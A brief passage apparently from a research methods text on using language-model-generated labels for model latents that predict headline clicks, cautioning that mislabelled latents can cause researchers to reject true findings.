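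Direct labelling also catches only some of the errors in discovery. If a description is wrong, the new labels will probably fail to predict clicks, and the researcher will reject the hypothesis even though the latent may track a real pattern. For example, if a latent responds to questions in headlines but the language model describes it as "surprise", the researcher could discard a true finding because it was mislabelled. Before giving up on a latent that predicts the outcome well, it is worth checking whether the proposed label matches its firings.
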